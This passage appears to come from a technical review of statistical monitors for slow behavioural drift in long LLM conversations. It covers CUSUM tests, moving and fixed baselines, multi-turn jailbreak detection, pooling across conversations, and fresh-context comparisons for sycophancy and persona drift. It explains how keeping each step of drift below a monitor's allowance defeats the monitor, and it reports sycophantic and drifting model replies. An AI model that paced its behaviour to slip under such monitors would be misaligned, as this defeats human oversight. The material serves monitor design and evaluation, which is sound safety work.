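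Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with ten normal readings followed by ten that are 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. No reading exceeds 3, but a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.6 raises an alarm on the third reading after the change. The alarm comes unusually early because two of those three readings happened to be very high.

The best allowance is half the shift the monitor is meant to detect, so k = 0.25 suits a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. Bourazas explains that no other test with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift faster. The single-reading alarm is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is the best choice for a shift of 6 standard deviations.

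A false alarm every 740 turns may still be too many, because the single-reading alarm would go off in about one in eight ordinary 100-turn conversations. Raising h to about 13 would reduce the CUSUM's false alarms to about 1% of such conversations, but the average delay in detecting the half-deviation shift would grow to 49 turns. CUSUM can therefore detect small changes, but it may take half of a long conversation to do so.

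A slow drift that keeps growing is easier to detect than a small constant shift. In the earlier 40-turn example, if a probe could measure the log-odds with noise of standard deviation 1, this CUSUM would raise an alarm at around turn 10, when the probability of the new answer is still only 12%.

### How a moving baseline hides drift

All of this assumes that μ stays fixed. Many monitors instead update their idea of normal as new readings arrive, because conversations change for legitimate reasons. A common choice is an exponential average:

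bₜ = 0.1xₜ + 0.9bₜ₋₁

The monitor then compares each reading with the previous baseline, so the gap is gₜ = xₜ − bₜ₋₁. Suppose the signal rises by 0.02 standard deviations every turn. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

gₜ₊₁ = 0.9gₜ + 0.02

The gap stops growing when g = 0.9g + 0.02, which is at 0.2. That is below the allowance of 0.25, so without noise the running total never leaves zero. The same CUSUM with a fixed baseline behaves very differently:

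| Turn | Total movement of the signal | Gap from moving baseline | CUSUM, moving baseline | CUSUM, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 41 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 | 8.4 (alarm) |
| 200 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 353 |

With the fixed baseline, the test raises an alarm at turn 41. With the moving baseline, the gap between the signal and the baseline settles at 0.2 and never exceeds the allowance, even though the signal moves by 4 standard deviations in 200 turns. Noise can still push the total over the threshold, and the constant gap makes this more likely. But once the gap has settled, an alarm is no more likely after the signal has moved 4 standard deviations than after it has moved 1.

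In general, a drift of c per turn and a baseline weight of λ produce a gap of c/λ. The monitor misses the drift if this gap is less than k, so here it misses any drift slower than 0.025 per turn. A weight of 0.01 would lower that limit to 0.0025, but such a baseline takes hundreds of turns to adapt, so in most conversations it would be almost the same as a fixed one.

Adding up the gaps doesn't solve this problem, because the gaps don't contain the evidence. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove a similar result in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* for baselines taken from a window of recent readings. Once a lasting shift fills the window, the monitor alarms no more often than it did before the shift. They point out that this also holds for CUSUM, and that someone can prevent the total from building up by keeping each step below the allowance.

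A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of flagging legitimate changes too. If a user moves from debugging code to writing a poem, the readings may shift permanently, and a monitor with a baseline taken during the debugging would keep raising alarms. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and detect every slow adversary. They haven't proved this, but any monitor that uses only the readings faces a trade-off between the two.

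One compromise is to use moving and fixed references together, as *Q-TRACE* (2026) does for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys. Its moving references cope well with slow, benign changes in the equipment and detect abrupt attacks, while its fixed references eventually catch attacks that build up too slowly for the moving ones. In a conversation, someone would still have to decide which of the fixed reference's alarms were caused by legitimate changes of subject.

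A fixed baseline also has to be accurate. If the monitor estimates μ from the first ten turns, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than the allowance. If the baseline is too low by that amount, an unchanged conversation looks shifted and triggers a false alarm about every 60 turns instead of every 737. If it is too high by the same amount, detecting a real shift of half a standard deviation takes about 130 turns instead of 29. A longer reference period reduces the error but leaves less of the conversation to monitor, and the drift may begin before the period ends. Şenol (2026) ran into that problem with 100-turn dialogues in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, where most CUSUM alarms were also late.

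### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to jailbreak attempts that spread over several turns. After each user message, and before the reply, their system reads the activations at layer 19 of Qwen 2.5 7B. It projects them onto five directions related to refusal, adds 64 learned features, and uses a small network to turn the result into a risk score r between 0 and 1. CUSUM then adds up the log-odds of these scores:

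Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log[rₜ / (1 − rₜ)] − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If the total is close to the threshold but hasn't reached it, a second network simulates how the activations might change over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with messages from attacks and eight with harmless ones. If the attack messages would increase the total much more than the harmless ones, the system raises an alarm early.

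Yan and colleagues measure how many turns the alarm comes before the model's first harmful reply. On three collections of attacks, the average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the first harmful reply.

How early the alarm comes depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three other classifiers flagged it. When one flag was enough, the alarm on the main collection came an average of 1.53 turns too late.

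To find out what each part contributed, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Attacks caught | Average lead, in turns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |

They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without it also caught more attacks, and sooner, as a lower threshold would. If the scores for attacks and harmless conversations follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the two mean scores are about 2.6 standard deviations apart in both versions. CUSUM may therefore have made the system less likely to raise an alarm without making it better at telling attacks from harmless conversations. Comparing the two versions at the same false-alarm rate would show whether this is the case.

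The full system did rely partly on the order of the turns. It gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation 91% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the researchers shuffled the turns. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the system couldn't succeed by recognising dangerous subjects. However, GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and Sheta and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on model-written chats flagged most real chats.

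The attacks in the main collection averaged about five turns, so this was hardly a test of slow drift. The formula also has a weakness that hardly matters over five turns but would matter over 100. Because κ is the average for harmless conversations, with no extra allowance, only the reset pulls the total down in an ordinary chat. In the standardised example, setting k to 0 and keeping h at 8 would shorten the time between false alarms from 737 turns to about 84.

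*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes another detector, which adds up how unpredictable each token is within a single prompt to find passages that an attacker has optimised by computer. Its main experiments also set k to 0. A threshold tuned on prompts of one length may likewise be too low for much longer ones.

### The boiling frog study

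*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) is the most direct study of how slow a drift must be to escape detection. It studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, instead of language models. The agents controlled four simulated robots.

For each robot, Hong trained a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the agent's action. A rise in its prediction error could show that something has gone wrong. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings:

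error after t steps = ε × t

The experiment used 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and three kinds of detector. The first flagged a sustained rise in the prediction error, the second a rise in its variance, and the third values above a high percentile of the normal range. As ε increased, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all over a narrow range. The midpoint of this rise, which Hong calls the detection threshold, was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for the four-legged Ant robot and between 0.007 and 0.012 for the one-legged Hopper with the first kind of detector.

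The threshold therefore depends on the detector and the system it monitors, so these numbers can't be applied to conversations. It also depends on how long the drift is monitored. Each run had at most 700 steps after the drift began, and a drift too slow to detect in 700 steps might be easy to detect in 7,000.

Larger and more accurate world models had almost the same thresholds. Hong's explanation is that the main detector measures error relative to its normal variation, and a better model reduces both. If language models behave similarly, a more accurate probe would help only if it raised the ratio of drift to noise.

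The detectors completely missed a second kind of disturbance, which rose and fell in a regular cycle of 100 steps:

error after t steps = ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t)

Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling out, and concludes that the prediction error contains no information about the cycle. But the prediction error is squared, so errors of opposite sign can't simply cancel. The two disturbances also differ in size. With ε = 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the cycle never exceeds 0.01. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest cycle reached 0.5, more than the total drift that the most sensitive settings detected in some robots.

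CUSUM can also miss cycles. Suppose a standardised reading swings from 1 to −1 and back every 20 turns. With k = 0.25 and no noise, the total climbs to about 4 in the high half of each cycle and returns to zero in the low half, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 8. With a cycle of 100 turns, the high half lasts long enough to set off the alarm. This matters because Gemma's factuality reading swung back and forth when two speakers argued.

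Some robots also failed before any alarm. With ε = 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifted data. Hopper was unstable anyway, falling in about half the runs with almost no drift. Still, the example shows that the acceptable detection delay depends on how soon the harm occurs, so an average delay of 29 turns is too long if the first harmful reply comes after ten.

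Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without drift. Hong concludes that the method is fundamentally unsuited to this signal because the normal prediction error doesn't vary around a constant level. The result shows that a standard CUSUM fails when its assumption of a constant level is wrong, but it doesn't rule out a version that first models the normal changes. Monitoring a conversation would also require such a version.

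### Dependent turns and unknown changes

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) explains that conversations break those assumptions because each message depends on the earlier ones and users adapt to the replies they get. For example, a reading of 12 is less surprising after another 12 than after an 8. Xie therefore recommends looking for a change in the distribution of each reading given the earlier ones, rather than in the overall distribution of readings.

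Ignoring this dependence causes many false alarms, because a few high readings in a row are no longer strong evidence of a change. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, or residuals. With a correlation of 0.5 and a normal average of zero, the residual is:

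eₜ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁

This restores the false-alarm rate but also removes part of the signal. After the first turn, a lasting shift of 0.5 raises the residual by only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. That is about 0.29 standard deviations of the residuals, which vary a little less than the readings. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 would then take about 67 turns to detect the shift instead of 29.

A stronger correlation between successive readings removes more of the shift from the residual. If the correlation were 1, the residual would be xₜ − xₜ₋₁, the change since the previous turn, which is the same signal a step monitor uses. Some of the agreement readings that Simhi and colleagues tracked changed direction almost as rarely as a random walk, and others about as often as independent noise. Real conversations may therefore lie anywhere between the favourable example and the case where slow drift is almost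 impossible to distinguish from normal wandering.

Xie also notes that behaviour may keep changing after it first shifts. A CUSUM with a fixed allowance works best for a single, constant shift. If the reading rises for 20 turns and then returns to normal, the total may fall back to zero before it reaches the threshold. If the drift speeds up, a larger allowance would work better later in the conversation than at the start.

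It may also be unclear which property will change. A monitor could run a separate CUSUM on each of ten directions, but if they were independent, false alarms would come every 74 turns instead of every 737. Raising the threshold h from 8 to about 12.5 would restore the original rate, but would increase the delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation from 29 turns to about 47. Monitoring ten directions is therefore practical, but the direction that changes may not be among them.

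Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, propose learning the direction while monitoring. Before each new observation, their method uses the earlier ones to choose a function f that it expects to be higher if a change has occurred. It then compares the result with the average of f over a set of normal examples:

return = f(new observation) − average of f over the normal examples

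The method treats this return as the result of a bet. If nothing has changed, no way of choosing f can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence of a change. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 1,000, false alarms will be at least about 1,000 observations apart on average, provided there are enough normal examples. In experiments, 30 were enough to control the false-alarm rate well. On three collections of real text and images, the learned functions detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

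However, Zhou and colleagues assume that the observations are independent. That may be reasonable for outputs from separate conversations, but not for successive turns of one conversation. The method also can't learn the direction of a change until part of the change has appeared in the data, which adds to the delay when the change is slow.

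## Monitors tested on 100-turn conversations

Şenol tried CUSUM and four similar detectors on 100-turn conversations. A program computed the correct answer to every question, which let Şenol check whether any detector gave a warning before accuracy fell. A smaller first study used short maths conversations to measure how much a model's own earlier replies hurt its accuracy.

### The same facts without the earlier replies

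In Study 1, a user revealed each of 48 school maths problems in four to nine pieces, one per turn. In one version, the model could read the whole conversation. In the other, it could read the same user messages but none of its own replies. The table gives the share of problems it solved after the last piece:

| Model | With its own replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
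| Llama 4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

The difference for Llama could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Mistral tended to keep generating requests for more information even after the last piece had arrived.

Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole gap to their content. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced replies with neutral text for five other models and found only a small average gain (0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1), which varied by model and task.

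Şenol then looked for warning signs in the turns before the last piece, using three measures that don't require the correct answer:

- consistency: how often repeated answers from the same context agree
- coherence: how rarely neighbouring steps in the model's reasoning contradict each other, as judged by a separate model
- stability: how similar the reasoning text is across repeated replies

None of them had a detectable relation to failure at the last turn. Measuring consistency requires at least two answers, and the models gave enough early answers on only 29 problems, so a weak relation is still possible.

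Another measure counted, turn by turn, how often the model was ready to answer when its own replies were removed but still asked for information when they were kept. This predicted in which conversations the model would still be waiting at the end somewhat better than chance (0.627 against 0.5). But the last turn before the final piece of information was a better predictor on its own (0.672), so the measure mostly showed that the model had already fallen behind.

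### Keeping records for 100 turns

In Study 2, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B tracked budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. Each user message reported events and asked a question about the current state.

For example, the user reports on turn 7 that warehouse B has received 40 crates of part X, and asks on turn 8 how many crates of it the warehouse now holds. In the full-history version, the model reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, with no sign of which were wrong. In the comparison version, it reads only the turn 8 message and a verified summary, the program's current record of the stock.

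Suppose the warehouse held 25 crates before the delivery of 40. The summary then gives the correct answer, 65. But if a model with the full history had earlier mistakenly put the stock at 35, it might add 40 to that and answer 75.

Questions often get harder as a conversation goes on, which could look like a decline in the model. Şenol therefore tested each model on single questions first and chose easy, medium and hard levels to suit its ability. Each model then had 30 conversations, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which difficulty changed at set turns.

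| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary than with the full history. Harder questions can't explain the collapse, because it also happened in conversations that stayed easy. After turn 20, accuracy in these conversations was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

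However, the same question can take more work to answer later in the conversation. A stock figure at turn 80 may depend on 80 turns of deliveries, transfers and corrections. Part of the decline may therefore come from the longer calculation rather than behavioural drift.

### Why the summary helped

The verified summary simultaneously shortens the context, removes the model's replies and supplies the correct state. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) separated the effect of a correct total from the effect of a short context. They had Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning mode off, open 120 files in sequence. Each file contained a number and the name of the next file, and the model had to report the sum of the numbers.

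| What the model could read at each step | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| Full history | 8 of 30 |
| Full history, with an instruction to keep notes | 30 of 30 |
| Short summary with the running total | 30 of 30 |
| Full history and the summary with the running total | 10 of 10 |
| Short summary with every number but no total | 4 of 10 |

The running total made the answers accurate, whether the context was long or short. The short context mainly cut the cost, to about a quarter. The model could also keep the total itself if it wrote it down at every step.

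A summary helps only if it contains the information needed to answer the next question. In a variant where the model had to add and subtract the numbers alternately, a plain running total didn't help. With 60 files, the model gave 3 correct answers out of 10 using the summary, 6 out of 10 using the full history, and 5 out of 5 using its own notes. Summaries written by a model under a 400-word limit failed in all six runs of the original task with 30 or 60 files.

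Many conversations, such as those about loneliness, also have no state that a program could verify. This remedy therefore wouldn't work in the therapy-like chats where Lu and colleagues found large movements away from the assistant character.

### Stronger models

All the models in Şenol's studies were much less capable than frontier models. This was partly deliberate, because the calibration needed models that got a fair share of the questions wrong. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, was too accurate for this even at the hardest levels.

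Models that reason before answering may avoid some of the collapse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in their earlier answers. When models answered directly, even very large ones made more mistakes as the number of planted errors rose. Qwen 3 models that reasoned first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

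More capable agents can still lose accuracy on harder work. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, data-analysis sessions averaging 33 requests. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. The most common long-range error was a step that was correct in itself but used an earlier wrong result, such as adding 40 crates to the wrong starting stock. Xu and colleagues didn't hold difficulty constant, so harder requests probably explain part of the fall.

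### Signals that stayed normal

Şenol had a full set of repeated replies only for GPT-4o-mini. With the full history, the measures changed as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In the warehouse example, adding 40 to 35 and getting 75 involves no contradiction, so coherence stays normal. If the model starts from the same wrong figure each time, its repeated replies will also be similar. Late in the conversations, repeated answers agreed with each other 64% of the time, although only 8% of answers were correct.

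Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved, and fell only after most of the accuracy was gone. A monitor that alarms only when consistency falls would miss the collapse as it happened. One that alarms on any change might detect the rise, but more similar replies could also mean that the model had become more reliable.

All these measures use the model's output. Şenol didn't read the model's activations, so a probe might have found a sign of the failure that the text didn't show. The number of steps an agent takes is another possible signal. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested took about four fewer steps per request late in a session, perhaps because they checked less. But an agent that sensibly reuses earlier results would also take fewer steps.

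### A decline that begins at turn 1

Şenol set alarm thresholds using the conversations with constant difficulty as examples of normal behaviour, aiming for false alarms in no more than 5% of them. But with the full history, accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, so the examples contained the failure the monitor was supposed to detect. In most set-ups, no threshold on accuracy met the 5% target. The other measures caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

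Using the start of the same conversation as the reference period doesn't solve this. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over the first 20 turns was:

(5 × 0.61 + 15 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.34

Its accuracy fell by 0.52 after the first five turns, to 0.09. This is only 0.25 below the monitor's reference, because the reference already includes more than half of the decline.

The verified summary prevented the collapse, so only the scheduled changes were left to detect. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy caught the change in 6 of 18 Llama conversations and 1 of 18 Gemma conversations. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the same Llama conversations and 16 of the Gemma ones, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

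These monitors couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first change sometimes came at turn 34, which made detection harder than necessary. Şenol later tried a CUSUM without this delay, using turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. Using accuracy, it caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes but raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations. A real product usually can't measure accuracy, because nobody has the correct answers. It could measure coherence, but the CUSUM caught only 5 to 8 of the changes that way. Both measures raised an alarm in 14 conversations, and coherence was earlier in only 4 of them.

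Neither kind of decline is a good test of very slow drift. The scheduled changes made the questions harder but didn't change how the model behaved. The collapse with the full history was mostly over within 20 turns. It may also have been sudden in each conversation, since the figures are averages.

### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Even a monitor with every correct answer available gets limited evidence from one conversation. Şenol calculates the limit for a monitor that scores recent answers as right or wrong, averages the scores, and raises an alarm when the average is too low.

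Accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. If the monitor averages the last W turns of m conversations, it has n = mW answers. Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, so at accuracy p its standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

For a 5% chance of a false alarm at one check, the threshold k must be 1.645 standard deviations below the old accuracy:

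k = p₀ − 1.645σ₀/√n

To detect the drop 80% of the time, the threshold must also be at least 0.842 standard deviations above the new accuracy:

k ≥ p₁ + 0.842σ₁/√n

Putting the first expression into the second gives the smallest detectable drop:

δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/√n

For one conversation with an accuracy of 0.8 and a 20-turn window, σ₀ is 0.4 and √n is about 4.47. σ₁ depends on δ, so the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. A drop of δ = 0.24 gives p₁ = 0.56 and σ₁ ≈ 0.50, which makes the right-hand side (0.658 + 0.418)/4.47, also about 0.24.

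A monitor that checks after every turn needs a stricter threshold. The last column below divides the 5% false-alarm allowance among the 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100:

| Conversations pooled | Answers in the window | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers usually depend on earlier turns, which makes small drops even harder to detect. In simulations, the actual detectors had an 80% chance of detecting a drop within 33 turns of a single conversation only if accuracy fell by about 0.5. The scheduled changes had lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so monitors of single conversations had little chance of detecting them.

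A slow decline also takes time to show up in the window. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.8 by 0.005 per turn. The average over the last 20 turns lags by about ten turns, so it takes about 58 turns to fall by 0.24. By then, the model's accuracy is down to 0.51. With the stricter threshold for repeated checks, the average takes about 86 turns to fall far enough, and accuracy is then 0.37.

The same reasoning applies to a probe. If its readings are independent and equally variable before and after the change, a single check of a 20-turn average can detect a shift of about 0.56 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.6 standard deviations by which accuracy fell when it dropped from 0.80 to 0.56. A probe would therefore help only if the drift were larger relative to the noise in its readings than it is in accuracy.

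### Pooling conversations

Averaging the same turn across several conversations reduces the noise. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three patterns of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. In the two unchanged groups for each model, it raised no false alarms for Llama and one for Gemma.

Two groups are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n groups is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

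f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two groups, that is 78%. Even with 12 groups and no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 22%.

Pooling conversations can show that a certain kind tends to get worse by a certain turn, but not whether a particular user's conversation has got worse. If accuracy in one of 18 conversations falls from 0.8 to zero, the average falls by only 0.044, which is below the detectable drop of 0.05 even for a single check. A fall of 0.06 in all 18 would be detectable in the average but far too small to detect in any one conversation.

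These tests also favoured pooling because the changes in each group came at the same turns. In real use, one conversation might drift at turn 15 and another at turn 70, so the average would fall later and more gradually. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out, for example if a model became more agreeable with some users and less so with others. If the average fell, a developer could refresh the task record in every conversation after turn 20, but couldn't tell from the average which users had already received wrong answers.

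## Comparing a long conversation with a fixed reference

An average over many conversations can't show which user's conversation has gone wrong. To find out, a developer can compare individual conversations with a fixed reference, such as the model's answers before the conversation began. As with activation capping, only the total distance from that reference matters, however small or large each step is.

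### Asking the same questions again

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used this method on conversations between two models. One played a person with a given age, job, worry and emotional state, and the other replied as a peer. Before the conversation, the researchers asked the model playing the person three questions, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" They asked again at set points during the conversation, using a separate call so that the questions couldn't alter the conversation itself. Each call contained the same system prompt and the conversation so far.

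The researchers turned each answer into a text embedding and calculated:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

E₀ is the embedding of the answer before the conversation, and Eₜ is the embedding of the answer at turn t. The score is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If the embedding rotated by 5° every turn, like the agreement direction in the earlier example, comparing each answer with the previous one would give a score of about 0.004 each turn, but comparing it with the first answer would give 1 after 18 turns.

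Luo and Laban used the drift score to test a new way of presenting the history, which labels each message as coming from the model or its partner. Compared with an ordinary transcript, these labels lowered the score by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. Eight of the nine reductions were statistically significant.

The labels had a far more visible effect on echoing, in which one speaker takes on the other's role. Human annotators found echoing in 82% of conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary transcript and in none with the new labels, yet the drift scores for that pair fell by only 0.024 to 0.042. The questions may have been a poor test for echoing, because a model that has started giving advice instead of asking for it can still reread its character description and describe the same motives as before.

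The size of the gap also depended on the questions in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues copied. Among six models that drifted, questions such as "Are we friends?" produced an average gap of 0.63 points on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?"

Copies also let a tester ask hundreds of questions at turn 40, whereas Şenol's monitors were limited to one scored answer per turn. By the earlier calculation, 360 answers are enough to detect a drop of 0.05 in accuracy with one check, if the tester knows the starting accuracy. Ding and colleagues paid about $51 for 1,440 answers from Claude Sonnet 5 in one experiment, so 360 would cost about $13, which is affordable for an audit but not for every conversation.

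Asking many questions in the same copy could distort the result. Ding and colleagues found that inserting a short, unrelated exchange, such as one about unit conversions, raised Sonnet 5's scores by 0.36 to 0.62 points. An earlier question might partly undo the drift in the same way, so each question should have its own copy.

The reference answers must also come from before the drift. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after one step of the coding session, 0.68 again at step 100, and 0.84 at step 1,500. A monitor that took its reference at step 100 would have measured a change of only 0.16 by step 1,500.

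The method for comparing answers also needs to be reliable. Across 57 sessions, five models that scored the same kind of answers gave average gaps ranging from −0.12 to 0.17, so even the direction of the change depended on which model did the scoring. Comparing embeddings doesn't require a scoring model, but it can fail to detect a small change of wording that makes an answer wrong.

Detecting the drift doesn't by itself correct it. When Leins and colleagues repeated the full character description only after the drift passed a threshold, the final symptom score was almost the same as when they repeated it on a fixed schedule.

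### The same request in a fresh context

Fixed questions may not cover the subject on which the model has drifted. A developer can instead send the user's current request twice, once with the full history and once in a fresh context, and compare the replies.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a tightly controlled version of this test on a speech model. The model received the same 90 seconds of audio after a fresh start and after a long conversation, with the same settings and position numbers. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain they are, was 0.28 after the fresh start and 7.76 after the conversation. Only the stored history differed, so it must have caused the increase.

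Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real chat histories affect models' replies. For two weeks, 38 students each used one continuous chat with GPT-4.1 Mini, making 90 requests on average. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without these histories. Llama 4 Scout's replies were overly agreeable 25% more often with a user's history, but also 15% more often with an artificial conversation unrelated to the user. Much of the change may therefore come from the presence of a long context rather than from what the user said. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with users' histories.

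A single comparison can't show when the change happened. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, reruns the same chatbot turns with different numbers of earlier messages to show how behaviour varies with that number. However, only long conversations have enough messages for the highest settings, and long conversations may differ from short ones in other ways.

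A fresh context is also a poor reference if the model already behaves badly in one. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions with the full conversation history and with a fresh context for each question. Removing the history made little overall difference to the themes of inner conflict in the answers. The themes were already present without the history, which only amplified them.

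The fresh context should still include the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, if the model in the long conversation has stopped following a restriction, such as the earlier ban on suggesting doses of medicine, the reply from the fresh context may suggest a dose too, and comparing the two replies won't reveal the problem.

Each check requires one extra reply, so checking every request would double the number of replies. The fresh request is short, so it takes less compute to process than the full conversation. But many requests, such as "make the second one shorter", make no sense without the history.

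Comparing activations can avoid generating a second reply. To detect instructions hidden in a text, *Get my drift?* (2024) takes the difference between the activation at the last token of the user's task alone and the activation after the model has also read that text. The same method could compare a fresh request with a long conversation, but the activations would differ for many harmless reasons.

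A projection that returns to its reference value doesn't prove that behaviour has recovered. In one test, Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards its usual position on the assistant axis after a coding session. The projection recovered, but the score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 points. This may be because they steered only one layer, as Lu and colleagues had found that capping one layer had no useful effect.

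### When the answers should differ

A different answer isn't necessarily a sign of drift. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, for example, the model should recommend different recipes than it would in a fresh context.

Questions with known answers make the distinction easier. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, had simulated users express a misconception, and then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. They counted only the answers that were right in a fresh context but changed to the user's error:

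sycophancy rate = changes from right to the user's error / answers right in a fresh context

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in a fresh context. With the chat history, 8 of those answers change to match the user's error, but 8 of the 20 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 80%, although 16 answers have changed. The sycophancy rate is 8/80, or 10%. In practice, when the user was right, the chat history corrected about 40% of the science answers that models had got wrong in a fresh context.

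Ordinary conversations usually have no answer key. One option is to ask questions whose answers the history shouldn't affect, but the model may answer those consistently even when it drifts on others. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models five simple factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?", and found no gap for 21 of them. That control was especially easy to pass because the score measured how assistant-like an answer was, and "56" sounds much the same in any context. But Gemma's accuracy on generic questions also barely changed when its answers about chakras reversed.

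Better questions would be close to the conversation's topic but have answers that nothing the user said could change. In a conversation about chakras, the model could be asked whether scientists have measured chakra energy. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gives some support for staying on topic, because Llama 3.1's answers to repeated questions varied more across conversations that kept to one subject. Another model could write the questions as the conversation develops, but someone would have to check the answers to those questions.

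A third context could help with requests that have no single right answer. It would contain the system prompt, the request and the relevant facts from the history, but none of the rest. The total difference then splits into two parts:

full history − fresh = (facts only − fresh) + (full history − facts only)

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job. The model outputs yes 20% of the time in a fresh context, 50% of the time when the context includes the user's savings and new job offer, and 80% of the time with the full history. The facts account for 30 percentage points of the increase, and the other 30 could be drift.

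Choosing the facts for the reference is difficult because a program can keep a verified record of a budget, but not of a friendship. A summary written by a model may be worse than the chat history, as Bensal and colleagues found with software that stores short notes about users. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 1.0% when they repeated the question in a fresh context, 5.7% with the chat history and 41.2% with notes from one memory product. They think the notes keep the user's misconceptions but lose the corrections. If the reference relied on notes like these, a fairly normal reply could look like drift.

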